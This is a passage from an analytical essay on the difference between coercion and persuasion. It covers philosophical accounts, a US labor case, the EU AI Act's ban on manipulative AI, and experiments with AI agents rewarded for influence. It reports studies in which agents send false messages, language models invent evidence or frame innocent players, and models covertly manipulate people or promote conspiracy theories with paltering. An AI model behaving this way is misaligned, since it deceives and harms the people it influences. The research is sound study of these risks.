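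An example with two factory owners on an island illustrates the last condition. The first kidnaps a man, abandons him on the beach, and plans to offer him a terrible job as the alternative to starving. The second, who had no part in the kidnapping, reaches the man first and makes the same kind of offer. The man has the same reason to accept either job. Zimmerman holds that both owners exploit him but that only the kidnapper coerces him.

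With a long enough record, a researcher could tell these two apart without a theory of rights, because only one of them took the man from the mainland. In another of Zimmerman's pairs, she would also need to know the intention of the person making the offer. One prosecutor charges a suspect with heroin trafficking because he has a strong case, and only later thinks of offering a lesser charge in return for evidence. Another has a weak case and brings the same charge to scare the suspect into a plea bargain. Zimmerman's intuition is that only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive.

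An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's article suggested a pair of cases that are harder for his account. In the first, a man steals a car that its owner needs to earn a living, then offers to return it if she does a moderately disagreeable task. In the second, she had stolen the car from him years before, and he takes it back and makes the same offer. In both cases he removes her from a situation she strongly prefers, so Zimmerman's conditions give no reason to treat the offers differently. The only important difference is that he had a right to take the car in the second case. Zimmerman says that his intuitions about the second case are not definite, and that we may have to give up a few intuitions to keep a good theory.

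That answer is fair for one odd case, but ordinary property seems to raise the same difficulty. A baker locks up his bread and then offers to sell a loaf to a hungry customer. The customer would strongly prefer an unlocked bakery, which is feasible, but the baker actively prevents it. Zimmerman could accept that the baker coerces her, or say that locking up one's own bread is not the relevant kind of prevention. The second answer is more plausible, but it makes his account depend on property rights again.

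Daniel Lyons had tried to combine the two baselines. On his formula, as Zimmerman reports it, a coercive offer is one that the speaker knows the listener is rationally reluctant to accept. The listener must also know either that she has a right to easier terms or that the speaker would have given her easier terms if he had not seen a chance to bargain. The formula covers the slave because he has a right to easier terms, and the addict because he would otherwise have been charged the usual price. Lyons also gave an example against theories on which coercion always involves a wrong. A donor threatens to stop funding a college unless it admits more women. He was never obliged to give the money, and his cause is just, but his threat seems coercive. Lyons later conceded that two odd counterexamples cast doubt on his own formula.

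### The gunman and the policeman

In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010), Scott Anderson rejects the search for a baseline that separates threats from offers. He says philosophers need one only because they think of coercion as pressure on the listener's will. If coercion just changes what the listener stands to gain or lose, a threat looks much like an offer, and something has to tell them apart. Anderson returns to an older view, in which coercion is the use of superior power to constrain what somebody can do, typically through force, violence or threats to use them. Police officers, robbers and jailers coerce people in this sense, even when they handcuff someone and leave no choice to influence. Anderson also held that even a bluff threat exploits a power that a false warning does not.

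In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson describes a gunman who threatens a passer-by and a policeman who threatens the gunman to make him stop. Both may use much the same threat. On a moralised theory, the policeman does not coerce the gunman if his threat is legitimate. Anderson thinks the policeman does coerce him and is justified in doing so. One of his reasons is that the state may stop private groups from enforcing even noble aims on other people. To explain why, he needs a word for what those groups do that applies whether or not their aims are good.

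An observer might be able to identify coercion in Anderson's sense by finding out who can hurt whom, who can resist and who can retaliate. Behavioural evidence bears on all of these questions about power. But the gunman and the policeman would both count as coercing, and the observer would still have to decide which of them did wrong. According to Kiener, defenders of non-moral accounts often admit that they cannot directly explain when coercion invalidates a person's consent or excuses what she did, and that they may need a moral judgement to do so.

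Nozick and Anderson therefore disagree partly about where the moral premise belongs. In cases like the slave's, Nozick uses it to decide whether there is a threat. Anderson defines coercion without it but needs it to judge whether the coercion is wrong. Neither account gives a researcher a way to conclude from facts about behaviour alone that someone acted wrongly.

### How much the listener's response matters

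Most theories of coercion give some role to the change in behaviour. Anderson breaks Nozick's account into eight conditions, and only one is that the listener refrains from the act the speaker wanted to prevent. The others concern the threat, the speaker's intentions and beliefs, and the listener's knowledge, beliefs and reasons for acting.

Whether someone who complies with a threat has been coerced depends, on most accounts, on why she complied. In an example from Kiener, a robber's victim thinks the gun is fake but hands over her money because she pities him. Her behaviour has changed exactly as he wanted, but on these accounts he has not coerced her. Some philosophers, including Grant Lamond, think that coercion does not require success. On their view, if she refuses and the robber carries out his threat, he has still used coercion on her, although he failed to change what she did.

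Zimmerman adds a condition about the strength of the pressure. Let A be the act demanded, T the threatened consequence, and u the value of an outcome to the listener. The speaker coerces her only if

u(A and not T) − u(not A and T) ≥ n

where n is some threshold. A robber who threatens her life easily passes it. Someone who says "your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" does not. Zimmerman has no clear intuition about a man who demands $199 and threatens to throw ink on a $200 blazer, and he doubts that the threshold can be made precise. The difference in value resembles the size of a shift, since a larger one should usually change more people's behaviour. In his theory it is necessary for coercion but not sufficient.

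### A forecast or a threat at the wire factory

Courts must answer such questions. In 1969, the year Nozick's essay appeared, the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide in *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* whether a company president had warned his workers or threatened them.

The Sinclair Company made wire and related products in Holyoke, Massachusetts. A strike closed it for about three months in 1952, and it reopened without a union. In July 1965 the Teamsters began recruiting there, and by the end of the summer 11 of the 14 journeymen wire weavers had signed cards choosing the union to represent them. The company's president responded with talks, letters and pamphlets. He said that the 1952 strike had almost put the company out of business and that it was still on "thin ice". He also said that a new strike could lead to the plant closing, because the parent company had factories elsewhere, and that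 the weavers might be too old and too specialised to find other work. One pamphlet had a cartoon of a grave being dug for Sinclair on its cover and listed local companies that unions had supposedly ruined.

A lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that the president had said to the workers that he did not intend to close the plant, but that a strike could lead to it. The president never said outright that he would close it to punish a vote for the union. The union lost the election seven votes to six, so at least five of the people who had signed its cards did not vote for it.

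The National Labor Relations Board, the agency that oversees such elections, set the result aside and ordered the company to bargain with the union. The company claimed a right to free speech. The Court upheld the Board and set out a test. An employer may predict what a union will do to his business, but the prediction must rest on objective fact and concern "demonstrably probable consequences beyond his control". If he implies that he might act on his own initiative, for reasons unrelated to economic necessity and known only to him, he is making a threat.

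The president failed this test. He had no support for assuming that the union would have to strike, since it had not yet made any demands. He also admitted that he had no basis for blaming unions for the other closures.

At the bridge, whether a statement is a warning or a threat depends on whether the speaker controls the outcome. The Court also requires evidence from employers. An employer who sincerely believes that a union will close the plant is not protected unless he can prove that it will, whereas a man who mistook a shadow for a crack in the bridge would not usually be accused of making a threat. The Court was stricter with employers because they have power over workers, who depend on them for a living and so tend to hear implications that a more disinterested listener might dismiss. The employer also knows the relationship best and can avoid overstatement.

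The test has an exception that seems odd when compared with the bridge cases. An employer may announce that he has already decided to close the plant if the workers unionise, even though closing it is entirely within his control. A man at the bridge who had already decided to smash the windscreens of disobedient drivers would not be excused for announcing it. The best explanation is probably that an owner may sometimes be entitled to close his business, while nobody is entitled to smash a stranger's windscreen. If so, the exception depends on an assumption about rights.

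Nozick's essay also considers an employer facing a union vote, and his two baselines help to explain the dispute in Holyoke. The first, the expected course of events, is what would have happened to the plant after a vote for the union if the president had no wish to influence the vote. He was reporting a danger if a strike would have ruined the plant, but creating one if he would have closed it out of spite. The second, the morally required course of events, depends on what he owed the workers, and Congress had answered that by giving them a legal right to organise without reprisals.

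The same law protects neither a threat nor a "promise of benefit". In the part of the case about the Gissel company itself, the Board counted promises of better benefits among the employer's acts of coercion. So an offer may interfere with workers' vote even if it makes them better off by any baseline.

The Board asked what impression the president's words "reasonably tended to convey", and the Court endorsed asking what the speaker intended and the listener understood. Nobody in the case tried to measure how many votes he had changed. An honest forecast, backed by the company's accounts, could have lost the union the same votes and been lawful.

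### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a change in behaviour as part of a legal test. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits certain manipulative AI systems, and the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* gives 2 February 2025 as its start date. The prohibition is still in force after an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, which according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* rolled back nothing that already applied. The amendment added two prohibitions to Article 5, one of them on non-consensual intimate material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* gives 2 December 2026 as their start date.

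The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which the Commission approved in February 2025, list four conditions that must all hold for the ban on manipulation to apply. The table splits the third condition into its two parts.

| What the authorities must establish | Would the size of the shift establish it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | No |
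| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | No |
| The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, leading to a decision they would not otherwise have taken | In part |
| They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | No |
| The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | No |

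There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm.

Even the third row requires something other than a measured shift. The Commission says the effect need not have fully materialised if there is enough evidence that the system is capable of causing it. For "material distortion", it draws on European consumer law, under which a practice must be likely to affect an average consumer's decision. It notes that this is not a statistical test, so nobody has to prove that the practice influenced a certain percentage of people. Like the Board in Holyoke, the authorities may act on the effect a message tends to have.

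Suppose an AI system writes the prompts for the blood pressure app. The false deadline is a deceptive technique, and it changes what the patient does. But the tablet does him good, so the prompt probably does not meet the ban's condition of significant harm. The ban probably would apply if the same false deadline changed the behaviour of patients on another drug just as much, but led them to take a dangerous extra dose. Other European laws might still forbid the blood pressure prompt.

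The Commission also describes lawful persuasion, which the ban does not cover. A system that persuades discloses its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to evaluate it and choose for themselves. Manipulation mostly relies on hidden techniques, often exploits psychological weaknesses, and tends to benefit the manipulator at the person's expense. For example, the Commission treats it as persuasion when a company reads its customers' emotions with their knowledge to give them better support, but as manipulation when a company does so secretly to offer products at higher prices when customers are most likely to buy.

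Consent can change whether a technique counts as manipulative. In the Commission's example, a language-learning system uses subliminal methods to help people learn faster. The Commission does not count this as manipulative if the system is open about it and its users have freely agreed. Two such systems could teach equally well even if only one had its users' consent.

The complaint that philosophers make about moralised definitions could also be made about some of this guidance. The Commission explains material distortion partly as influence that goes beyond lawful persuasion, and treats compliance with other laws as a sign that persuasion is lawful. That may not help a company much in working out whether its system is lawful. The tests of openness, accuracy and consent are more useful because a company can apply them without already knowing whether its system is lawful. The guidelines are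 not binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

Franklin and colleagues objected to a 2023 draft of the Act because it protected people's behaviour but not their preferences. A system could change someone's preferences now and affect their behaviour only much later, when nobody would connect the two. The final text still refers to behaviour. The Commission has partly met the objection by including the formation of opinions and beliefs in its interpretation of impaired decision-making, but the authorities must still link the technique to a harmful decision.

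### Whether the law needs the word

Wright (2022), in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law*, doubts that lawyers should use the concept of coercion at all. He argues that it has no reasonably definite meaning, in general or in any particular area of law, and that it distracts courts from what matters. For example, an Oregon statute makes it a crime to compel "or induce" someone to act through fear of certain harms. Wright complains that the statute leaves open how reasonable the fear must be and how serious the injury, so read literally, it might cover a threat to step on someone's toes.

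A defendant in an American federal court can plead coercion if he reasonably feared immediate death or serious injury and had no reasonable way to avoid the danger. Wright criticises this defence because a man who was eager to commit the crime anyway might meet every part of the test. The threat would not have changed what he did, so the measured change in behaviour would be zero, but he might still have a defence.

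Wright takes this as a sign that the concept is confused, but it may show only that people use the word to answer different questions. Kiener gives the example of someone who threatens to break your window unless you kill a person. The threat wrongs you, but a broken window is far too small a harm to excuse a killing. Some theorists conclude that there are several kinds of coercion, one for each legal or moral question, while others conclude that there is one kind, whose threshold varies with the question.

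However, the wire factory judgment gives Wright some support. The statute used the word "coercion", but the judges decided the case by asking whether the president had evidence for his forecast, whether the closure was within his control, and how workers who depended on him would understand his words. A researcher could record the answers separately, without combining them into a score for coercion.

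## Simulated agents rewarded for influencing each other

In simulations by Jaques and colleagues, an agent earned a bonus for changing what other agents did, regardless of how it changed them. This is roughly the reverse of the wire factory case, where the judges did not need to know how many votes the president had changed. If such a bonus favours lies and threats, these agents had a chance to learn to use them.

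### Apples and a dirty river

In two games, Cleanup and Harvest, five agents gather apples worth one point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more are left, so agents that pick too many ruin the orchard. In both games, each agent gains in the short run by letting others do the cleaning or limit their picking, but all the agents do better if they all cooperate.

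Jaques and colleagues tested three forms of the bonus. The first rewarded influence through visible actions, and the second rewarded influence through symbols sent to the other agents. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others and calculated its own bonus from those predictions. The table compares the group's total score at the end of training with those of ordinary learning agents and of an earlier method that penalised unequal rewards.

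| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning agents | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Bonus for influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Bonus for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Bonus computed from each agent's own predictions | 392 | 588 |

In four of the six comparisons with ordinary agents, the bonus roughly doubled the total. A Cleanup run in which only one agent received the bonus for influence suggests how. That agent moved only to fetch apples, while the others wandered as they waited for apples to grow. An agent that could not see the apples could therefore infer from its movement whether any had grown. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the dance bees use to tell each other where food is. The signal was accurate, though the bonus did not reward accuracy. In the best setting for Cleanup, however, the influenced agents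 also received a bonus for being influenced, so apples were not their only reason to pay attention.

A group's total reward can be high even when one agent does badly. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to pick apples, and the total rose because one fewer agent was taking them. Jaques and colleagues excluded those runs. They also weighted the totals by how equally the agents shared the reward, and the agents with the influence bonus still did best.

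They also built a simpler test, in which one agent is locked in a box and another can either let it out or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. An ordinary agent never opened the box. An agent with the influence bonus opened it in 88 per cent of runs, because a freed agent behaves very differently from a trapped one. But if both agents started outside and one had a button that shut the other in, pressing it would also change the other agent's behaviour and so earn a bonus.

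### The freedom to ignore a message

Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent's actions might influence another agent in a non-cooperative way, but they argue that messages are safer. Nothing forces a listener to act on a message, and in their experiment the listener learned its moves only from its own score in the game. It should therefore change its move only when the message helps it score more, so a message that has influence must contain something useful. Because of this argument, they tried rewarding the part of the agent that chose its messages for influence alone, with no reward from apples, and in Cleanup that setting worked best.

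The listeners seem to have been selective, since a speaker's influence rose above its own average in fewer than one time step in ten. Jaques and colleagues also compared 100 combinations of training settings and random starting points, and found that agents who were influenced more tended to earn more. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, so influence statistically accounts for about 45 and 12 per cent of the variation in reward, respectively. Some of the correlation may come from the settings themselves, since agents that learn well for any reason may become better at both reading messages and finding apples.

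The argument fails for threats. Suppose the bridge is worth 10 to the driver and the longer road 6. The man at the roadside credibly threatens to smash her windscreen if she crosses, which cuts the value of the bridge to 2. She is free to ignore him and cares only about her own payoff, so she takes the road because 6 is more than 2. Compare her with a driver who thinks the bridge is worth 10, not knowing that a crack has already reduced its value to 2, and who then hears an honest warning.

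| | Honest warning | Credible threat |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the bridge if the man did not exist | 2 | 10 |
| Value of the bridge once he has spoken | 2 | 2 |
| Value of the road | 6 | 6 |
| Gain from heeding him | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| What she would get if he did not exist | 2 | 10 |
| Overall effect of his being there | 6 − 2 = +4 | 6 − 10 = −4 |

Given what the man has said, both drivers gain 4 by responding. But one driver is 4 better off than if the man were not there, and the other is 4 worse off. The listener's freedom to ignore a message guarantees only that responding is better than ignoring it, which is also true when the message is a credible threat.

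The correlation between being influenced and earning more would not reveal coercion either. Among threatened drivers, those who give in get 6 and those who drive on get 2, so the most influenced drivers earn the most, as in Cleanup. The rise in the group's score is better evidence that influence did some good in these games, because it comes from a comparison with groups in which nobody earned the bonus.

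A symbol can carry a threat in both games, because agents can fire a beam that takes fifty points from whoever it hits and one point from the agent that fires it. If an agent always signalled before firing at anyone who came near its apples, other agents would have good reason to heed the signal. This was hard to learn in the message experiment because the bonus applied only to the choice of symbols. Firing earned no bonus, so an agent would carry out the threat only if scaring off a rival earned back the point. With different point values, extortion could be worthwhile, and the listener would be just as free to ignore the message.

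Jaques and colleagues point out that their agents met repeatedly, so a liar would lose its influence over time, but they grant that this might not hold in one-shot encounters. A liar may keep its influence even in repeated encounters. In the betting game that Sahbane and colleagues used, a signaller lied in one round in ten, and the bettor still did best by following its signals.

### A liar on a shared channel

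In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained a team of simulated robots to cooperate over a shared message channel. They then replaced one robot with an agent rewarded only for its own score. Only this agent kept learning, so the rest of the team could not learn to ignore its false messages. In two of the three tasks, six robots explored a map and earned points for reaching unvisited squares. In the third, sixteen robots had to reach their own goals without getting in each other's way.

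| Task | Whose average score | Newcomer silent | Newcomer sends messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a map | Newcomer | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| | Team | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Exploring half a map | Newcomer | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| | Team | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reaching goals | Newcomer | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
| | Team | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

The newcomer more than doubled its score in every task when it could send messages, at the team's expense. To interpret the messages, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct what a robot had seen, using only the message it sent. The team's messages were truthful, but the newcomer sent false ones, for example misreporting which squares it had covered in the exploring tasks.

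The experiment shows that false messages can greatly raise an agent's score when agents compete for the same thing and the listeners keep trusting the messages. When the newcomer had its own half of the map and nothing to compete for, sending messages made no difference to its score. The newcomer was not rewarded for influence or for doing harm, so the experiment does not show that an influence bonus makes agents lie. Blumenkamp and Prorok stress that such an agent need not be hostile by design, only indifferent to the others' rewards.

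The last column partly supports Jaques and colleagues. Once the team could learn again, it recovered nearly all of its losses, and the newcomer earned less than it had when silent. Listeners who keep learning can protect themselves from a liar. But learning would not protect the driver from a man who really does smash windscreens, because the better she understood him, the more reliably she would obey.

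### The same ingredients in a companion and a villain

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) describes a video game opponent that chooses its moves by adding up three quantities. The first is its own *empowerment*, the greatest amount of information, in bits, that its choice of actions could carry into what it later senses. An agent has high empowerment when it has many distinct options, and little when it is stuck in a corner. The second is the player's empowerment, which counts negatively. The third is the opponent's influence over what the player will sense. Because this influence is over the player's sensations rather than the player's actions, it is not a shift-only measure, but like those measures it doesn't show whether the influence does the player any good.

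Guckelsberger and colleagues simulated a player and an opponent on a platform surrounded by lava. When the opponent could push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked the way back. When it could also heal, it still pushed the player in, but began healing when the player was close to death. This kept the player alive and under the opponent's control, but too weak to reach the platform. The researchers call this the behaviour of a super-villain. When they gave the opponent's own empowerment less weight, it let the player die.

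An earlier version of the scheme produced helpful characters. According to *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018), a companion that maximises the player's empowerment has a motive to protect and help. The villain's cruelty therefore came from the designers' choice to put a minus sign in front of the player's empowerment. The influence term mainly kept the opponent near the player, which is compatible with either protecting or harming them. Guckelsberger and colleagues described selected scenes, which show that healing someone is not always kind, but they did not measure how often each behaviour occurred.

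The same objective can lead to cooperation or domination without a change in its sign. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), which describes the influence bonus as rewarding an agent whether or not its target benefits, also reports on pairs of agents joined by a tendon. Each agent maximised its own empowerment. Agents of similar strength cooperated, while a stronger agent came to dominate a weaker one. Knowing the objective alone would not have been enough to predict which would happen.

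### Language models that learn to sway a vote

More recent experiments use language models and real sentences. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025), models play a version of the game Among Us, in which four crewmates try to identify and vote out one hidden imposter. After each message, the game asks every living crewmate whom they would vote for. A crewmate who has just spoken earns

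r = B(after) − B(before)

where B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the true imposter. This reward takes account of the facts, as a shift-only measure cannot, because it pays only for moving people towards the right answer. The imposter learned from the same quantity with the sign reversed.

Together with training in how to interpret the discussion, this reward doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with ordinary training. But the crewmates sometimes invented evidence to get the right person voted out. Suppose one crewmate saw Green leaving the room where the body was and says so, while another didn't see it but says the same thing because it sounds convincing. If Green is the imposter and both are equally persuasive, they earn the same reward. Because the reward depends on who the imposter really is, it separates crewmates who inform others from imposters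 who mislead them, but it doesn't distinguish honest crewmates from dishonest ones. Sarkar and colleagues consider inventing evidence potentially dangerous outside the game and recommend training for truthfulness.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, came closer to rewarding the shift itself. In one task, the other players voted on a proposed team, read a message from the model in training, and voted again. The model's reward depended on whether the final vote went the intended way and on how far the other players' votes had shifted. All five models they trained got better at this. In another task, the model played a character who knows who the werewolf is and tries to get an innocent player voted out instead. The models learned to do this too, though less evenly.

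Zhang and colleagues conclude that a designer should check whether the agent understands the situation, whether its message has the intended effect, and whether that effect serves an appropriate goal. They warn that rewarding only the effect risks producing influence that works but is misaligned. They also admit that their measures do not show why the other players moved. A model might have succeeded through evidence, clarity, repetition or confidence, or by exploiting a quirk of the models it was talking to.

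### Paying for the listener's benefit

Some designers have tried to fix the bonus by including the listener's interests. *PIMAEX* (2025) has a term that multiplies an agent's influence by the reward of the agent it influences, so a speaker shares in the listener's good or bad results and is penalised if the listener's score is negative. But this term doesn't separate a threat from a warning. The driver gets 6 on the road in either case, and if the shift is also 1.65 bits in each, the term comes to 1.65 × 6 = 9.9 for both men. *PIMAEX* has another term for the long-term value of the influence to the influenced agent, but it would help only if it compared the driver's position with what it would have been without the threat.

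*CARGO* (2026), a method for training vehicles to drive cooperatively, combines one agent's influence on another's next action with what that action adds to the team's results. This makes sense for vehicles that share a goal. The man at the bridge and the driver have different goals, so a designer applying the method to them would first have to decide how to weigh his quiet street against her longer journey.

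A better fix would reward the speaker according to how much better or worse off his presence makes the listener, which is +4 for the warning and −4 for the threat. In a simulation, the researcher can easily calculate this by running the game again without him. With real people, the researcher has to estimate it, and simulated listeners are a poor guide to how people behave. Zhang and colleagues note that success against other language models does not show that a model will succeed with humans, who may interpret confidence, deception and uncertainty differently. The simulated driver obeys any threat that makes the road worth more than the bridge, but a real driver might call the police or be angry enough to cross the bridge anyway.

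## Experiments comparing honest and manipulative persuasion

Researchers can also run experiments that randomly assign real people to an honest or a manipulative speaker. The two groups start out alike on average, so a difference in their later behaviour is a difference in how much their behaviour changed. Most of the recent experiments use language models as speakers, and many measure people's ratings of their beliefs instead of their actions. Almost none involves a threat, so they provide more evidence about lies and manipulation than about coercion.

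### More and less manipulation from one model

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each participant considered whether to support a public policy, how to split money between two investment funds, or which of two food supplements to prefer. They then either read a set of cards that favoured one side or chatted for at least five rounds with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model. Afterwards they gave their view again and could act on it, for example by giving up part of a bonus payment to a campaign group. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, and told participants so at the end.

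In both chat conditions, the model had a hidden goal of moving people in one direction. Its instructions in the manipulative condition were to use particular tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, while those in the milder condition prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone. Because the goal was hidden, even the milder condition is a poor example of honest persuasion, and the experiment compares more manipulation with less. Anyone who defines manipulation as covert influence would count both conditions as manipulative.

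Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of responses under the manipulative instructions and in 8.8 per cent under the milder ones. The table gives the share of participants who responded in each way. Participants counted as having strengthened their view only if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

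| Outcome | Milder instructions | Manipulative instructions | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened their view | 55% | 56% | 47% |
| Policy: changed sides | 46% | 49% | 31% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 39% | 40% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: strengthened their view | 42% | 49% | 17% |
| Finance: changed sides | 62% | 65% | 35% |
| Finance: invested their bonus | 60% | 62% | 52% |
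| Health: strengthened their view | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Health: changed sides | 41% | 55% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 11% | 10% |

On public policy, none of the differences between the two sets of instructions was statistically significant. Manipulative tactics were more than three times as common under the manipulative instructions, but almost the same share of people gave money (175 of 1,193, compared with 174 of 1,192 under the milder instructions).

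There may still be a difference that the experiments did not detect. By a standard calculation, the donation figures are compatible with a true difference of nearly three percentage points in either direction. The figures for changing sides on a policy are compatible with anything from a two-point advantage for the milder instructions to a ten-point advantage for the manipulative ones. The yes-or-no outcomes could also hide a difference, because a move from 49 to 51 counts the same as a move from 5 to 95.

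In finance and health, people were significantly more likely to strengthen their view under the manipulative instructions, and on health they were also more likely to change sides. This may not mean that manipulation works better when money or health is at stake, because the milder health model may have been less engaging. Participants rated it as less knowledgeable, at 2.8 out of 5 compared with 3.3, and less helpful, and it did worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. Akbulut and colleagues looked for manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear how much more manipulation the health and finance participants met.

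In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the position the model argued for when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because a person was already resisting. The counts of tactics are also uncertain. The model that counted them was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but matched human labels only 57 per cent of the time on a set chosen to include difficult ones.

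### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans across four studies each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. They then discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. The model was equally free to lie in both conditions, which differed only in the conclusion it argued for.

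Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The two changes did not differ significantly in size, and the plausible range for the gap was about −1 to 4 points. An automated fact-check rated 26.5 per cent of the relevant claims false when the model argued for a theory and 11.8 per cent when it argued against one, so its arguments against the theories were more truthful but still not honest.

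These two shifts run in opposite directions, so they are not a matched pair. A measure that recorded direction would distinguish them on average. It would also usually show which speaker was moving people towards a falsehood, but only because the fact-check rated 91 per cent of the participants' theories false and 2 per cent true.

Large changes were also more common among people who heard arguments against their theory. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16 per cent of them, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. The scale may explain part of the gap, because a rise of 40 points is impossible for anyone who starts above 60, as is a fall of 40 for anyone who starts below 40. The average starting point was 55, so the top of the scale probably limited more people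 than the bottom did.

Participants' opinions of the model would not have revealed in which condition it was less truthful. They rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, and they thought the model was about equally unbiased in both conditions. Their trust in AI also rose more when the model had argued for a conspiracy theory.

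None of the four studies included a group who had no persuasive conversation, because earlier work had found almost no change in people who chatted with a model about something else. An experiment by an overlapping team supports this choice for honest persuasion. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited people who held conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Conversations that argued against those theories lowered belief by about 7 points more than a chat on an unrelated subject did, and by about 6 points more than a list of facts did. The team did not test arguments for the theories, so we don't know from this experiment whether deception would have worked as well.

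### Misleading people with true statements

Costello and colleagues repeated their first study with ordinary GPT-4o and got similar results. In Study 3 they told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, which made the two shifts in belief unequal. Arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguments for them now raised it by only 4.6.

This is partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it had about two-thirds of the effect it had in Study 2. The researchers did not preregister Study 3 and treat its results as exploratory.

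Even so, people can be misled without being told anything false. Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose in the quarter of each study's conversations where the model's claims in favour of the theory were most accurate, by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. They call the use of true statements to create a false impression *paltering*. The man at the bridge could palter by telling the driver that engineers had inspected the deck that morning, but not that they had found it sound.

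A fact-checker who checked each of his sentences separately would find them all true. A measure that considers both the shift and the truth of individual statements will therefore detect the man who invents a crack but miss the man who mentions the engineers. The evidence for how well paltering (misleading people with true statements) works is weaker than the main results, because accuracy was not randomly assigned to conversations. Some theories may have more real evidence behind them, which would make them easier both to defend truthfully and to believe.

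### Beliefs, posts and corrections

In Study 4, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Among participants who heard arguments against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory had much less effect on posts. Three of the four models followed their instructions and raised belief by 16 to 23 points, but the share of participants willing to publish a supporting post rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

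Two influences can therefore match on one behaviour and differ on another. In Study 4, beliefs shifted by similar amounts, so a researcher who recorded only beliefs would have missed the large difference in posts. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, the difference might disappear for a false claim that sounds respectable. For ethical reasons the posts were never published, so they show only what people said they would do.

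All four studies ended with a correction for participants who had heard arguments for a theory. They read that the model might have used false information, then talked to another model that rebutted the first model's false claims. In Study 1, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In Study 4, both groups had the corrective conversation, which reversed the effect of the arguments for the theories but preserved the effect of the arguments against them.

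This result is the best evidence from these experiments that honest and dishonest influence can produce observably different behaviour. The test resembles telling the driver the facts and watching which way she goes. But the correction wasn't neutral, because the second model was also persuading people, and it pushed belief below the starting point. The correction also depended on knowing which claims were false. Nobody tested whether a dishonest "correction" could undo honest persuasion too, and rebutting false claims may do little for someone who was misled by true ones.

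### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 888 people to take a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. Each question had two possible answers, one of them indisputably correct. 180 people worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. The human persuaders earned money for succeeding. The quiz takers knew that their partner might not be helpful.

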